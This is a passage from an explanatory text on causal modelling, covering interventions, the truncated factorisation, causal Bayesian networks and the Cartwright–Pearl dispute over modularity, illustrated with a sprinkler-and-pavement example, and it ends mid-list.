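The best reason to expect mechanisms to be autonomous is that they are often separate physical processes. The gardener's habits determine when the sprinkler runs, while the sprinkler's position and the slope of the ground affect whether water reaches the pavement. Replacing the gardener doesn't move the sprinkler. Lange and Kording make a similar point about a hose, which can wet the ground without changing how rain affects it.

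Processes that look separate can still share a part. If two sprinklers draw water from the same pipe, fitting a larger nozzle to one may reduce the pressure at the other. Lange and Kording also note Cartwright's objection that in some systems no physically possible intervention changes just one mechanism.

Autonomy also makes models easier to revise. Replacing the gardener with the coin toss changes only two of the nine numbers in the garden's factorisation, but all sixteen entries in the full probability table. We can keep the other seven numbers without collecting new data. This shows why autonomous equations would be useful, but not that we should expect to find them. The success of local repairs is better evidence for that. A mechanic can replace a car's brakes without working out again how the engine behaves. But cars are designed to be repairable in this way, so their example is weaker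 evidence about systems without such a design, such as economies.

Another argument comes from how people make judgements. Someone who knows the garden can estimate how often the pavement gets wet on dry-season days when the sprinkler is on, without knowing how often the gardener waters. To estimate the chance that it is the dry season when the sprinkler is on, they would also need to know the gardener's habits and the length of the seasons. If people find the first kind of question easier, as Pearl observed about diseases and their complications, that may be because its answer depends on only one mechanism.

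Lange and Kording give some reason to trust such judgements. They argue that people are good at applying causal knowledge to new situations, and that they often gain it by intervening and watching the result. But they also report that people sometimes see causes where there are none to get a workable model. The judgement of a plumber who has changed many nozzles should therefore count for more than that of someone who has only watched sprinklers run.

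### Questions to ask about an equation

A good first question about any equation is what could change it, and the answer differs among the four kinds of equation that Koopmans identifies in economic models. An equation for economic behaviour may change when people learn something new. An institutional rule, such as a tax schedule, may change when legislators vote. A technological equation, such as one for how much wheat a field produces, changes when someone invents a better method. An identity, such as total income being the sum of its parts, holds by definition and doesn't describe a mechanism.

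Deriving an equation from a theory doesn't make it autonomous. Qin thinks autonomy disappeared from econometrics textbooks because their authors assumed that models based on theory were automatically the correct structural ones.

We should also ask which changes the equation needs to hold under. Wold recommended that modellers state the domain in which they intend their models to be valid. To predict the effect of a timer, we need a wetness equation that still holds when the sprinkler rule changes. It doesn't matter that the equation would fail if someone relaid the pavement, unless the owner plans to do that as well as install the timer.

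We can now take each change on the list and ask whether it would require rewriting the equation. Suppose the owner puts a glass roof over the garden. Rain no longer reaches the pavement, so the wetness equation changes. The gardener will probably also water more often in the rainy season, because the flower beds are now dry all year. The rule "water on 80% of dry-season days and 20% of rainy-season days" is therefore not autonomous with respect to the roof. The rule "water when the soil is dry" might be autonomous, but using it would require adding soil moisture to the model. Rules that serve a purpose often behave like this, because people may change their habits to serve the same purpose in new circumstances.

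One warning sign in the equation itself is a coefficient that we can't explain without describing some other mechanism. To explain why the pavement is wet on 66% of days with the sprinkler on, we have to mention the gardener's habits and the length of the seasons, neither of which affects how water reaches the pavement. Another sign is that several coefficients can only change together, as in Woodward's reduced-form equations.

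Haavelmo was suspicious of equations that fit with fewer variables than theory suggests, since the missing ones may not have varied. If all our records came from the dry season, the probability of a wet pavement would be exactly 0.1 + 0.5X, and season would seem irrelevant. In the rainy season, the probability would become 0.4 + 0.5X. Inputs that have always moved together cause a similar problem, because we can't tell from the data what happens when one moves alone.

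Sometimes the direction of the arrows depends on the intervention. Lange and Kording describe a ring of dominoes in which each can knock over either neighbour. The direction in which someone pushes the first domino determines the direction of the causal chain. A graph based on a push one way would therefore have its arrows backwards for a push the other way.

A relation can hold under a wide range of interventions without being a structural equation for any particular variable. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and Lange and Kording point out that it predicts well under interventions on any of the three. But heating the gas raises its pressure in a rigid tank and its volume in a cylinder with a freely moving piston, so we need to know about the container before we can decide which variable the equation determines.

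A long record of stability is reassuring only if other mechanisms changed during that time. Statistical tests of invariance rely on the same idea. If the gardener's habits and the seasonal pattern stay the same for thirty years, the pavement will be wet on about 66% of the days when the sprinkler is on throughout that period. The figure will still rise to about 75% once a timer takes over the sprinkler.

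## Computing an intervention and reading the arrows as causes

Suppose the owner of the garden takes over the tap and keeps the sprinkler on every day. The gardener's rule then no longer determines whether it runs, and we represent this by changing one line of the model. The operation do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the distribution of the noise as they were. For do(X = 1), the garden becomes:

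Z := U_Z

X := 1

Y := 1 if U_Y < 0.1 + 0.5X + 0.3(1 − Z), otherwise 0

S := 1 if U_S < 0.1 + 0.8Y, otherwise 0

U_X still takes a value each day, but nothing depends on it any more. We write P(z, y, s | do(X = 1)) for the distribution that the altered model generates.

Haavelmo had reasoned in a similar way about national income in 1943. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl credits Wold and Strotz's *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems* (1960) with first explicitly describing an intervention as "wiping out" an equation. Wold and Strotz wanted to know what a single coefficient means causally when several variables affect one another. They treated such a system as an approximation to an underlying causal chain, or as a description of that chain's equilibrium.

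To delete the right equation, we need to know which one sets the variable. In Koopmans's example market, demand is q = 100 − 2p and supply is q = 10 + p. Suppose the government fixes the price at 20. Deleting the supply equation gives q = 60, while deleting the demand equation gives q = 30. Pearl points out that economists who write both equations with q on the left can't analyse price controls unless they also specify which equation the control replaces. In his own version, producers set the price, so the control replaces their equation. The consumers' equation stays and gives the quantity consumers want to buy, here 60.

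### Deleting arrows

People usually show an intervention on the graph by deleting the arrows into the variable it sets. In the garden, do(X = 1) deletes Z → X and leaves the other three arrows. This "graph surgery" isn't identical to replacing the equation, though textbooks often treat the two as equivalent. do(X = 0) and do(X = 1) delete the same arrow, so the graph doesn't show which value we chose.

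In August 2026, Makhija proved a precise version of the equivalence and checked it by computer in Lean. We can replace the equations first and then read the arrows off the new functions, or read the arrows off the old functions first and then delete those into the intervened variables. The theorem states that both routes lead to the same graph. The proof considers each variable V in turn:

- If the intervention sets V, its new function is a constant. No variable can change a constant, so no arrow enters V, and surgery deletes exactly those arrows.
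- If the intervention doesn't set V, its function is the same as before and so are the arrows into it. Surgery leaves them alone too.

This needs no assumption about the noise, and it holds even for graphs with cycles, but the graph must show only dependencies that the functions use. A cautious modeller might draw an arrow Z → S even though the function for S ignores Z. Surgery for do(X = 1) leaves that arrow in place, and the function still ignores Z. Makhija shows that the drawn graph and the functions agree after a given intervention only if every unused arrow points into a variable that the intervention sets.

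Makhija also proves that if two successive interventions set the same variable, the later value replaces the earlier one, and that if they set different variables, their order doesn't matter. An intervention can change a variable only by setting that variable or one of its ancestors. For example, scattering sand on the pavement to make it less slippery can't change whether the sprinkler runs.

All of these results are about equations on paper. Whether the altered equations describe the real garden depends on autonomy.

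### Deriving the truncated factorisation

Under both assumptions, we can predict the effect of the intervention do(X = x) in a Markovian model from observed probabilities, without knowing the functions.

1. By autonomy, the real mechanisms of the other variables stay the same when someone sets X. The altered model, with its old functions and old noise distribution, therefore describes the system after the intervention.
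2. Deleting arrows can't create a cycle, and the remaining noise terms are still jointly independent. The altered model is therefore Markovian too, and by the causal Markov theorem its distribution factorises along the altered graph. This step uses independent noise.
3. The factor for X is 1 if the value of X is x, and 0 otherwise.
4. For any other variable, the factor in the altered model is P(fᵢ(paᵢ, Uᵢ) = vᵢ), as in the proof of the Markov theorem. By autonomy, the function and the noise distribution are the same as before. By independence, the same expression also gives the observed probability P(vᵢ | paᵢ) in the undisturbed system.

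The result is the truncated factorisation:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over all variables except X,

for all values in which X is x, and zero otherwise. If an intervention sets several variables, we drop the factor for each of them.

Autonomy is enough to define the intervention and to simulate it, provided that we know the functions and the joint distribution of the noise. Replacing the functions with observed probabilities also requires the noise terms to be independent. They are not independent in the two-variable model of sprinkler and wetness, which leaves the season in the noise. Dropping the factor for X leaves only P(y | x), so the formula predicts that the pavement will be wet on 66% of days if the owner keeps the sprinkler on. The correct figure is 75%, because the pavement gets wet on 25% of days whether or not the sprinkler runs, and on another 50% of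 days only if it runs.

Even with independent noise, we may not be able to estimate every probability in the formula from the data. If the gardener had never run the sprinkler in the rainy season, we couldn't learn from the records how often it wets the pavement then.

Wang and colleagues trace the formula to a 1986 paper by Robins, who called it the g-computation algorithm formula. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines later rediscovered it independently and named it the manipulation theorem.

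### The garden with the sprinkler kept on

In the garden, dropping the factor for the sprinkler gives

P(z, y, s | do(X = 1)) = P(z) P(y | X = 1, z) P(s | y).

The table compares this distribution with the one on days when we merely find the sprinkler on, leaving out slipperiness for now.

| | Sprinkler found on | Sprinkler set on |
|---|---|---|
| Dry season, pavement wet | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Dry season, pavement not wet | 0.32 | 0.20 |
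| Rainy season, pavement wet | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Rainy season, pavement not wet | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Pavement wet, both seasons | 0.66 | 0.75 |

As with the coin toss, the two columns differ only in how they weight the seasons.

If the owner instead keeps the sprinkler off, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25. The sprinkler's effect on wetness is therefore 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The observed difference is only 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32, because the gardener waters mostly in the dry season, when there is less rain to wet the pavement. The dry season is 60 percentage points more common on days with the sprinkler on than on days with it off, and it lowers the chance of a wet pavement by 30 percentage points whether the sprinkler is on or off. The observed difference therefore understates the effect by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18.

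If we keep the sprinkler on, the pavement is slippery on 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of days. If we keep it off, the pavement is slippery on 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 30% of days. The sprinkler's effect on slipperiness is therefore 0.40, whereas the observed difference between days with the sprinkler on and off is 62.8% − 37.2%, or about 0.26. The intervention doesn't affect the season. Summing the formula over wetness and slipperiness leaves only P(z), so half of the days are still in the dry season.

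There is also a shortcut. The truncated factorisation lacks only one factor of the original, so for values in which X is x we can get it by division:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(X = x)) = P(v₁, …, vₙ) / P(x | pa_X),

where pa_X stands for the values of X's parents. The gardener's records contain 24% dry-season days with the sprinkler on and the pavement wet. Since the sprinkler runs on 80% of dry-season days, the figure under do(X = 1) is 0.24 / 0.8 = 0.30. For the rainy season, it is 0.09 / 0.2 = 0.45. As Bareinboim, Brito and Pearl note in *Local Characterizations of Causal Bayesian Networks*, this means that we can compute the effect of setting X without the whole graph, as long as we know X's parents.

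Dividing by a probability never makes a number smaller, so P(y | do(x)) can't be less than P(x, y). In the garden, the sprinkler is on and the pavement is wet on 33% of undisturbed days, so keeping the sprinkler on would leave the pavement wet on at least 33% of days. This bound doesn't require any knowledge of the seasons.

### The same distribution with one arrow reversed

Now reverse the arrow between season and sprinkler and leave the rest of the garden as it was. The new model replaces the first two equations with

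X := 1 if U_X < 0.5, otherwise 0

Z := 1 if U_Z < 0.2 + 0.6X, otherwise 0

where U_Z is now uniform between 0 and 1. The graph is still acyclic and the noise is still independent. The joint distribution is also identical. For instance, a dry-season day with the sprinkler on and a wet pavement has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.24 in both models.

The truncated factorisation works mechanically on either graph, but it gives different answers.

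| | Season → sprinkler | Sprinkler → season |
|---|---|---|
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(X = 0)) | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| P(Z = 1 given do(X = 1)) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| P(Z = 1 given do(X = 0)) | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(Z = 1)) | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| P(Y = 1 given do(Z = 0)) | 0.50 | 0.65 |

In the reversed model, the sprinkler has no parents, so dropping its factor leaves the rest of the distribution as it is on days when we find the sprinkler on. Every observed difference then counts as an effect of the sprinkler. Turning it on makes the dry season more likely, and the drier weather cancels part of the direct wetting, which again gives 0.50 − 0.18 = 0.32. The same 0.18 came from the gardener's habits in the original model, but here it comes from the sprinkler's effect on the weather.

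The two models also predict different effects of changing the season. In the original model, switching to the dry season reduces rain but increases watering, and the pavement is wet half the time in either season. In the reversed model, the sprinkler does not depend on the season, so switching to the dry season only reduces the rain.

Reading the arrows as causes means using them to predict the effects of interventions. This reading can't come from the factorisation, since both models fit the same distribution. The reversed model's predictions about interventions are wrong because its equation for the season isn't autonomous.

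### Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network

Pearl's definition of a causal Bayesian network makes those predictions part of what the graph means. It starts with a whole collection of distributions, one for each possible intervention, along with the undisturbed one. In the garden, we can leave each of the four variables alone, set it to 0 or set it to 1, so there are 3⁴ = 81 distributions. A DAG is a causal Bayesian network for such a collection if three conditions hold for every intervention do(X = x), where X may now be a set of variables:

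1. The distribution after the intervention factorises along the graph.
2. Every variable in X takes its assigned value with probability 1.
3. Every variable outside X has the same conditional distribution given its parents as it has without the intervention, for all parent values that are consistent with x.

Condition 1 refers to the original graph, which still has the arrow that the intervention breaks. This causes no problem because an arrow only permits dependence, so a distribution in which the sprinkler ignores the season also factorises along that graph. The condition rules out interventions that create dependences the graph doesn't allow. For example, suppose that whoever turns on the tap also treats the pavement, making it more slippery in one season and less slippery in the other. The probability of slipperiness given wetness might stay the same on average, so condition 3 could hold,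 but slipperiness would now depend on the season even among wet pavements.

Condition 2 is that the intervention succeeds. This condition would not hold if the gardener sometimes switched the sprinkler off after the owner had switched it on. Condition 3 expresses autonomy using probabilities instead of equations.

Suppose the original model is true and the owner turns the sprinkler on. The reversed graph then fails condition 3. Condition 1 holds because arrows connect every pair among season, sprinkler and wetness, and slipperiness depends only on wetness. Condition 2 holds because the sprinkler is on. But the reversed graph makes the sprinkler a parent of the season, so condition 3 requires the dry season to have probability 0.8 when the sprinkler is on, as it does on undisturbed days. After the intervention, that probability is 0.5.

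Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the three conditions are equivalent to the truncated factorisation. To derive the factorisation, they use condition 1 to write the distribution after the intervention as a product of one factor per variable. Condition 2 makes the factors of the intervened variables equal 1 for values consistent with x, and condition 3 lets them replace each remaining factor with its value in the undisturbed system. To prove the converse, they sum out the other variables from the truncated factorisation to recover each conditional distribution. They say that, as far as they know, nobody had published a proof of the equivalence before.

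The truncated factorisation is the more convenient form for calculating, and it produces all 81 of the garden's distributions from nine numbers. The three conditions help more with drawing the graph, because a modeller can take one variable at a time and ask whether its parents shield it from interventions elsewhere.

The definition of a causal Bayesian network doesn't mention equations or noise. Wang and colleagues state that every Markovian model with autonomous equations gives a causal Bayesian network, and that for every causal Bayesian network there is a Markovian model that gives the same distribution under every intervention. The equations add information only for counterfactual questions, about what would have happened on a particular day.

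### Seeing the parents and setting them

Pearl's definition implies that, for any variable V, observing all of V's parents at values pa gives V the same probabilities as an intervention that sets them to those values.

- By condition 3, P(v | pa) in the undisturbed system equals the probability of v given pa after the intervention.
- By condition 2, the parents have the values pa with probability 1 after the intervention, so conditioning on them changes nothing. The probability of v given pa after the intervention is therefore simply P(v | do(pa)).

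Together, these give P(v | pa) = P(v | do(pa)). The pavement is wet on 60% of dry-season days with the sprinkler on, and it would also be wet 60% of the time if we could set the season to dry and the sprinkler to on. Observing only some of the parents isn't enough, as the difference between 0.66 and 0.75 shows. Once we have set all the parents, intervening on any other variable except V itself doesn't change the distribution of V.

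The parents of the variable that we set are useful too. If we sum the division formula over all variables except X, its parents and some outcome Y, we get

P(y | do(x)) = the sum over pa_X of P(y | x, pa_X) P(pa_X).

Statisticians call this adjusting for the parents of X. We did this above when we averaged the two seasons' figures with equal weights. If nobody has measured the parents, we may be able to adjust for other variables instead. Wang and colleagues describe the back-door criterion, which allows us to adjust for any set of variables that contains no descendants of X and blocks every path between X and Y that starts with an arrow into X. Suppose the gardener looks at the soil instead of the calendar, so that the graph contains Z → soil → X. If nobody has recorded how dry the soil was, we can still adjust for the season, Z, because it blocks the path X ← soil ← Z → Y.

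### What the arrows assert

A missing arrow in a causal Bayesian network is a claim about interventions. According to Bareinboim and colleagues, if there is no arrow from W to V, then once we have set V's parents, setting W as well doesn't change the distribution of V. The garden example has no arrow from season to slipperiness, so if someone keeps the pavement wet by hand, it is slippery 90% of the time in every season.

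They also give a version that considers two variables at a time. If there is no arrow from W to V, changing W while holding all the other variables except V fixed must leave the distribution of V the same. This is easier to judge because it doesn't require knowing V's parents in advance. To recover the full definition, they need further conditions, including the rule that seeing the parents is equivalent to setting them. For example, a graph with just A → B has no missing arrow into B, so a claim about missing arrows alone would let P(b | do(a)) take any value, whatever P(b | a) is.

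An arrow from W to V, in contrast, means only that V may respond to W when we hold the other variables fixed. In the garden, someone who changed only the season would miss the arrow from season to wetness, because the resulting changes in rain and watering cancel out. They would also have to hold the sprinkler fixed.

Mixing interventions with observations can also mislead. Keeping the sprinkler on has no effect on the season, but it does affect what we can infer about the season from a wet pavement. If the owner keeps the sprinkler on, 40% of wet days are in the dry season (0.30 / 0.75), compared with 20% if the owner keeps it off (0.05 / 0.25), because the water must then have come from somewhere else. Bareinboim and colleagues therefore think that claims about missing arrows are easier to judge when they refer only to interventions.

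A wrong judgement about an arrow can matter a great deal. Berzuini and Bernardinelli (2026), in *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research*, discuss a trial of drugs for heart attack survivors. Frequent premature heartbeats were known to predict sudden death in these patients, so suppressing them seemed sensible. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died on them than on placebo.

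Suppose we draw the graph drug → premature beats → death. Without a direct arrow from drug to death, the drugs can affect survival only through the beats, so the trial's result would mean that suppressing the beats is itself harmful. If we add that arrow, suppression might help while the drugs do harm in some other way, and a different drug might be worth trying. Heart damage might instead cause both the beats and the deaths, in which case there should be no arrow from beats to death. The trial established the drugs' total effect but couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

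Berzuini and Bernardinelli add that believing an effect is too small to matter doesn't justify leaving out its arrow, because a missing arrow means the effect is exactly zero. They suggest keeping the arrow and stating in words how large the effect could be. This seems sensible, because a reader can dispute a stated limit more easily than a missing arrow.

### Changing a rule without fixing the variable

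Many policies change how a variable responds to its causes without setting it to one value. Suppose the owner tells the gardener to water half as often, so that the sprinkler runs on 40% of dry-season days and 10% of rainy-season days. We then replace the factor P(x | z) with these new probabilities, rather than dropping it, and keep the other factors. The pavement is wet on 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30% of dry-season days and 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 45% of rainy-season days. Over the two seasons together, the share of days with wet pavement falls from 50% to 37.5%.

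The new rule can give the variable different parents from the ones it had under the old rule. In the larger garden, which has a separate variable for rain, Pearl's example is a policy of turning the sprinkler off whenever it rains. This adds an arrow from rain to sprinkler. A policy of turning it off whenever the pavement is wet would be harder to represent, because the new arrow would create a cycle.

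A rule can also have no parents, like the coin toss that replaced the gardener earlier. The coin toss removes the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, though it doesn't hold the sprinkler at one setting. Since the sprinkler then has no parents, conditioning on it is equivalent to setting it, and the pavement is wet on 75% of the days when the coin comes up "on". This is why a randomised trial can estimate the effect of giving everyone a treatment, even though only some participants receive it.

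Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines state a general theorem for changes of this kind in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*. They add the policy to the graph as a variable, with an arrow into each variable it changes directly. In their illustration, drinking affects smoking, and both affect cancer. A completely effective ban on smoking removes the arrow from drinking to smoking, because drinkers can no longer smoke. A higher cigarette tax makes smoking less common but leaves the arrow, because drinkers may still smoke more than other people. In both cases, we replace only the factor for smoking.

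With the policy in the graph, we can use d-separation to identify which observed rates will stay the same under it. Smoking is a collider on the path policy → smoking ← drinking → cancer, so conditioning on smoking opens the path, and the cancer rate among non-smokers can change under a ban because they would then include all the drinkers who used to smoke. Conditioning on drinking as well blocks the path. We can therefore predict the cancer rate under a ban by averaging the current rates among non-smokers at each level of drinking, weighted by that level's share of the whole population.

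Berzuini and Bernardinelli use the same device for studies in different hospitals or countries. They add a variable that labels the setting and draw an arrow from it to each variable whose mechanism may differ. Where they omit the arrow, they assume the mechanism is the same in every setting, or close enough for the decision at hand.

The theorem doesn't determine what the new rule will be. To predict the effect of a tax, someone has to estimate how many people at each level of drinking would still smoke, which isn't in the existing data. Spirtes and colleagues also exclude policies that reverse an arrow. Pressing the accelerator makes a car's motor turn its wheels, but when the car rolls downhill, the wheels can turn the motor. No single acyclic graph covers both cases.

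They give an example of a prediction that went wrong for a different reason. A research institute funded by car insurers found that the occupants of smaller cars were more likely to die in accidents. Others used this result to argue that making all American cars smaller would increase road deaths. But the risk in a small car also depends on the size of the other cars it might hit, and the policy would have changed those too. The analysis treated each car separately, so it had no variable for the rest of the traffic.

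## Disputes over modularity

The truncated factorisation gives the right answer only if someone can override one mechanism without disturbing the rest. A model is modular if this is true of every mechanism in it. Some philosophers treat modularity as part of what makes equations causal, while Nancy Cartwright argues that most real systems lack it.

Philosophers also disagree about whether modularity explains the causal Markov condition, the claim that a variable, given its direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect. If modularity did explain it, the separate assumption of independent noise might be unnecessary.

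### Cartwright's carburettor

A carburettor mixes petrol with air before the mixture burns in a car's engine. Cartwright, in *Causation*, takes a description of one from a popular book about machines and turns part of it into four equations:

- petrol in chamber := f(airflow; α) × pumped petrol + α′ × petrol leaving the emulsion tube
- airflow := g(air pressure in chamber; β)
- petrol leaving the emulsion tube := h(petrol in the tube, air pressure in chamber; γ)
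- air pressure in chamber := j(suction of the pistons, throttle setting; σ)

The five Greek letters are parameters that all depend partly on the geometry of the chamber. Changing any one of the equations therefore means redesigning the carburettor, which changes the others too. For example, an engineer might widen the venturi, the narrow passage that the air flows through, to let in more petrol. Cartwright says this will probably be counterproductive, because it also affects the drop in air pressure that sucks petrol out of the nozzle.

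She contrasts the carburettor with a circuit diagram that Pearl used in a lecture, in which every connection had its own physical component. Engineers usually can't spare that much space and material, so they make one part do several jobs. She accepts that, for a modular system, it makes sense to ask what would happen if someone changed only one variable. But she argues that many causal systems aren't modular, so modularity can't be what makes a relation causal.

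### Overriding an equation

Pearl (2007), in *Hunting Causes with Cartwright*, replies that we can override an equation without changing its parameters. His example is two falling objects with accelerations a₁ = g and a₂ = g. Nobody can change gravity for only one of them, but if we catch the first, its acceleration becomes 0 and the second keeps falling. Similarly, a flow regulator on the emulsion tube could fix how much petrol leaves it without altering the chamber.

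Suppose the garden's owner replaces the paving with rougher slabs that drain better and give more grip. The equations for wetness and slipperiness both depend on the paving, so both change. The chance of a wet pavement halves in every condition, and the chance that a wet pavement is slippery falls from 90% to 50%. The owner can still override wetness alone by covering the pavement with a tarpaulin, and the slipperiness equation then correctly gives a 10% chance of a slippery pavement.

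Predicting the effect of the new paving is harder. With the new paving and the sprinkler kept on, the pavement is wet on 37.5% of days and slippery on 25% (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.375). Someone who revised only the wetness equation would predict that it is slippery on 40% (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.375).

Pearl's reply therefore works for do(X = x), which needs only an override, but in making it he concedes that we can't redesign mechanisms one at a time. Whether a particular override leaves the other equations unchanged also depends on the physical system, since a bulky regulator, for example, might obstruct the air.

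### Hypothetical surgery

Pearl also argues that replacing an equation is a step in a calculation, so nobody needs to be able to make the same change physically. In his example, no available law or campaign can stop people smoking, but a government can stop cigarette advertising. Researchers can still define the effect of smoking on cancer and use it to evaluate an advertising ban. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban would cut smoking from 20% to 15% of adults, smoking raises everyone's risk of lung cancer by 14 percentage points, and advertising affects cancer only through smoking. The ban would then lower the lung cancer rate by 0.05 × 14 = 0.7 percentage points.

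Under this defence, knowing the effect of an ideal intervention isn't enough to forecast the effect of any real policy. Cartwright complains, in a passage that Pearl quotes, that governments never intervene so precisely. Pearl answers that we can analyse a messy policy by breaking it down into ideal interventions. That seems right when we know which mechanisms the policy affects, as we assumed for the advertising ban, but it doesn't help if the policy changes a shared feature that nobody has noticed.

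### Putting the shared feature in the graph

A third option is to make the geometry of the chamber a variable, with an arrow to each of the four quantities. A redesign then changes the value of this variable but not the functions. Woodward's requirement that coefficients be separately changeable favors this option, since it implies that the original four equations don't yet describe separate causal relations.

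Taking this option means accepting that the original equations were not autonomous with respect to redesign. It also means treating the geometry as a cause like any other, which Cartwright rejects. In her view, the design explains why these causal laws hold and isn't one of the causes they relate. I‑beams and bolts don't act on the petrol the way air pressure does. Her distinction matters little for prediction, because comparing different carburettors requires a variable for what differs between them, whether or not we call it a cause.

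### The toaster

*Modularity* (Cartwright 2001) describes a toaster that is a harder case for Pearl. When the toast is done, a lever moves, pushing the rack open and breaking an electrical circuit. A bolt joins the rack to the lever, so the rack must move exactly as the lever does. Cartwright asks how any cause could affect only the rack.

Overriding doesn't work here as it did with the falling objects, because holding the rack in place also holds the lever in place. To replace only the rack's equation, we would have to remove the bolt first. We could then hold the rack while the lever moved and broke the circuit, as the model predicts. This test makes clear what it means to say that the lever drives the rack. But it requires a toaster without the bolt, and Cartwright was asking about the toaster as built.

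She also points out that universal modularity would have odd consequences for a device that works only in a vacuum, inside a sealed case that nobody can open without affecting every part at once. Someone who thinks all causal systems are modular must say either that such a device is impossible or that nothing inside it causes anything else. The defender can reply that we need only be able to describe the intervention, not carry it out, as with doubling the distance to the moon. Modularity then becomes much easier to satisfy, but it no longer implies that anyone could use the causes to control their effects.

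Daniel Hausman offers a more general reason to expect modularity. Any event has many causes, including helpful conditions and the absence of disturbances, so two effects will rarely share all of them. Something could probably disturb one effect without disturbing the other. Cartwright answers that disturbances often destroy the link between cause and effect, whereas modularity in her sense requires a separate influence that can move the effect through its whole range of values.

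Researchers can also run experiments without being able to change each cause separately. For example, giving patients a drug makes them feel cared for, which may help them recover. Cartwright notes that researchers normally allow this second effect and give the control group a similar treatment without the drug. If the recovery rate is 30 percentage points higher with the drug than with no treatment, and 12 points higher with a placebo, we can attribute the other 18 points to the drug, assuming the two effects are additive. The example does not show that changing each cause separately is impossible, since a doctor could in principle give the drug without the patient's knowledge.

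Neither side has counted how many systems are modular, so Cartwright's claim that modularity "generally" fails goes beyond her examples. Pearl's claim that he has yet to see an economic system that isn't modular, in his sense of overriding, has the same weakness. Someone planning an intervention needs to know whether that action would leave the model's other equations unchanged, not how often systems are modular in general.

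### Variables linked by definition

Some models are not modular because two of their variables describe the same thing. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, use the example of a bird trained to peck at anything red. A model might have one variable for an object's coarse colour, red or blue, and another for its exact shade, such as crimson or cyan. A crimson object cannot become blue and stay crimson, so do(colour = blue) makes no sense if the equation for shade must stay the same. A garden model with variables for both the month and the season would have the same problem.

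The Markov factorisation doesn't reveal this problem. If we draw an arrow from shade to colour, P(colour | shade) is always 0 or 1, and the joint distribution still factorises.

Mossé and colleagues address a dispute of this kind about racial discrimination. In a well-known experiment, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names, and those with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann object to the seemingly natural inference that race affected the callbacks. They argue that if race is a social construction, names and schooling may partly constitute it. Race and name then can't appear in one model as separately changeable variables.

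One earlier response was to study the effect of perceived race instead. Mossé and colleagues think this has the same problem, because perceptions of race are just as closely tied to perceptions of names and education. They propose two models, one with race as a variable and one with its constituents, and a rule that translates the values of the second into values of the first. Each model has to be modular on its own, but this doesn't require changing race while holding its constituents fixed.

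The translation works only if intervening on the detailed model and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then applying it to the coarse model. Suppose the bird pecks at 90% of crimson objects and 90% of scarlet ones. Setting the colour to red then has the same effect whichever shade we use. If the bird pecks at only 50% of scarlet objects, the effect depends on the shade, so "set the colour to red" is ambiguous, much like "set total cholesterol to medium".

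The same can happen with résumés. Changing "Greg" to "Jamal" and changing "Harvard" to "Howard" might both change the race an employer infers, but have different effects on callbacks. Mossé and colleagues accept that someone must then decide how to combine these effects, and that this is partly a moral judgement about what counts as discrimination. They also leave open whether any plausible translation would work even approximately across settings. Their proposal makes it possible to model race as a cause, but whether race is a useful variable still depends on evidence.

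### A water tank at equilibrium

A model can also lose modularity if it describes only the state a system settles into. Suppose water runs into a tank from a tap and out through a drain, and each litre raises the water level by one centimetre. For simplicity, let the outflow in litres per minute be k times the depth in centimetres, where k depends on how far the drain is open.

With an inflow of 4 and k = 0.2, the water settles at a depth of 20 cm, where 4 litres flow out each minute. In general, the outflow at equilibrium equals the inflow, so someone who records only settled values might write:

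outflow := inflow

depth := outflow / k

If the tap and drain settings vary independently from day to day, these equations fit the records perfectly. The graph is acyclic, and the distribution factorises according to it. The model also correctly predicts what happens when someone adjusts the tap or the drain. For example, opening the drain to k = 0.4 lowers the depth to 10 cm and leaves the equilibrium outflow at 4.

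If k stays at 0.2 and a pump holds the depth at 10 cm, the drain carries 0.2 × 10 = 2 litres a minute, and the pump removes the other 2 litres of inflow. The model instead predicts that 4 litres a minute still flow through the drain, because the intervention replaces only the equation for depth and keeps "outflow := inflow". That equation fails here because it relies on the depth being free to adjust.

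Setting the outflow causes a different failure. If someone fits a valve that lets out exactly 3 litres a minute, the model predicts a depth of 3 / 0.2 = 15 cm. But the tap still supplies 4 litres a minute, so the water rises by 1 cm every minute until the tank overflows.

Splitting the variables by time fixes both problems:

outflow now := k × depth now

depth a minute later := depth now + inflow − outflow now

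If we open the drain to k = 0.4 when the depth is 20 cm, the outflow rises to 8 litres in the first minute and the depth falls to 16 cm. In the next minute the outflow is 6.4 litres and the depth falls to 13.6 cm. The outflow eventually approaches 4 litres a minute and the depth approaches 10 cm. The settled records did not show the drain's temporary effect on the outflow or the process that restores the balance.

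This remedy works only if we can measure the variables over short enough intervals. Cartwright reports Kevin Hoover's point that some economic quantities make sense only over long periods, so a cause and its effect may overlap in time. For such quantities, an equilibrium model may be the only one available, and its users need to know which interventions it can model correctly.

### From modularity to the Markov condition

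Hausman and Woodward (1999), in *Independence, invariance and the causal Markov condition*, argue that anyone who thinks causes can be used to manipulate their effects is already committed to the Markov condition. Their argument, with the supporting assumptions that Suárez and San Pedro (2008), in *Causal Markov, Robustness and the Quantum Correlations*, identify, has four premises:

1. If two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause.
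2. The model includes all common causes of its variables.
3. Each variable also has causes outside the model, which can play the role of interventions on it.
4. The model is modular: when someone sets a variable, at least within some range of values, the equations for the other variables stay the same.

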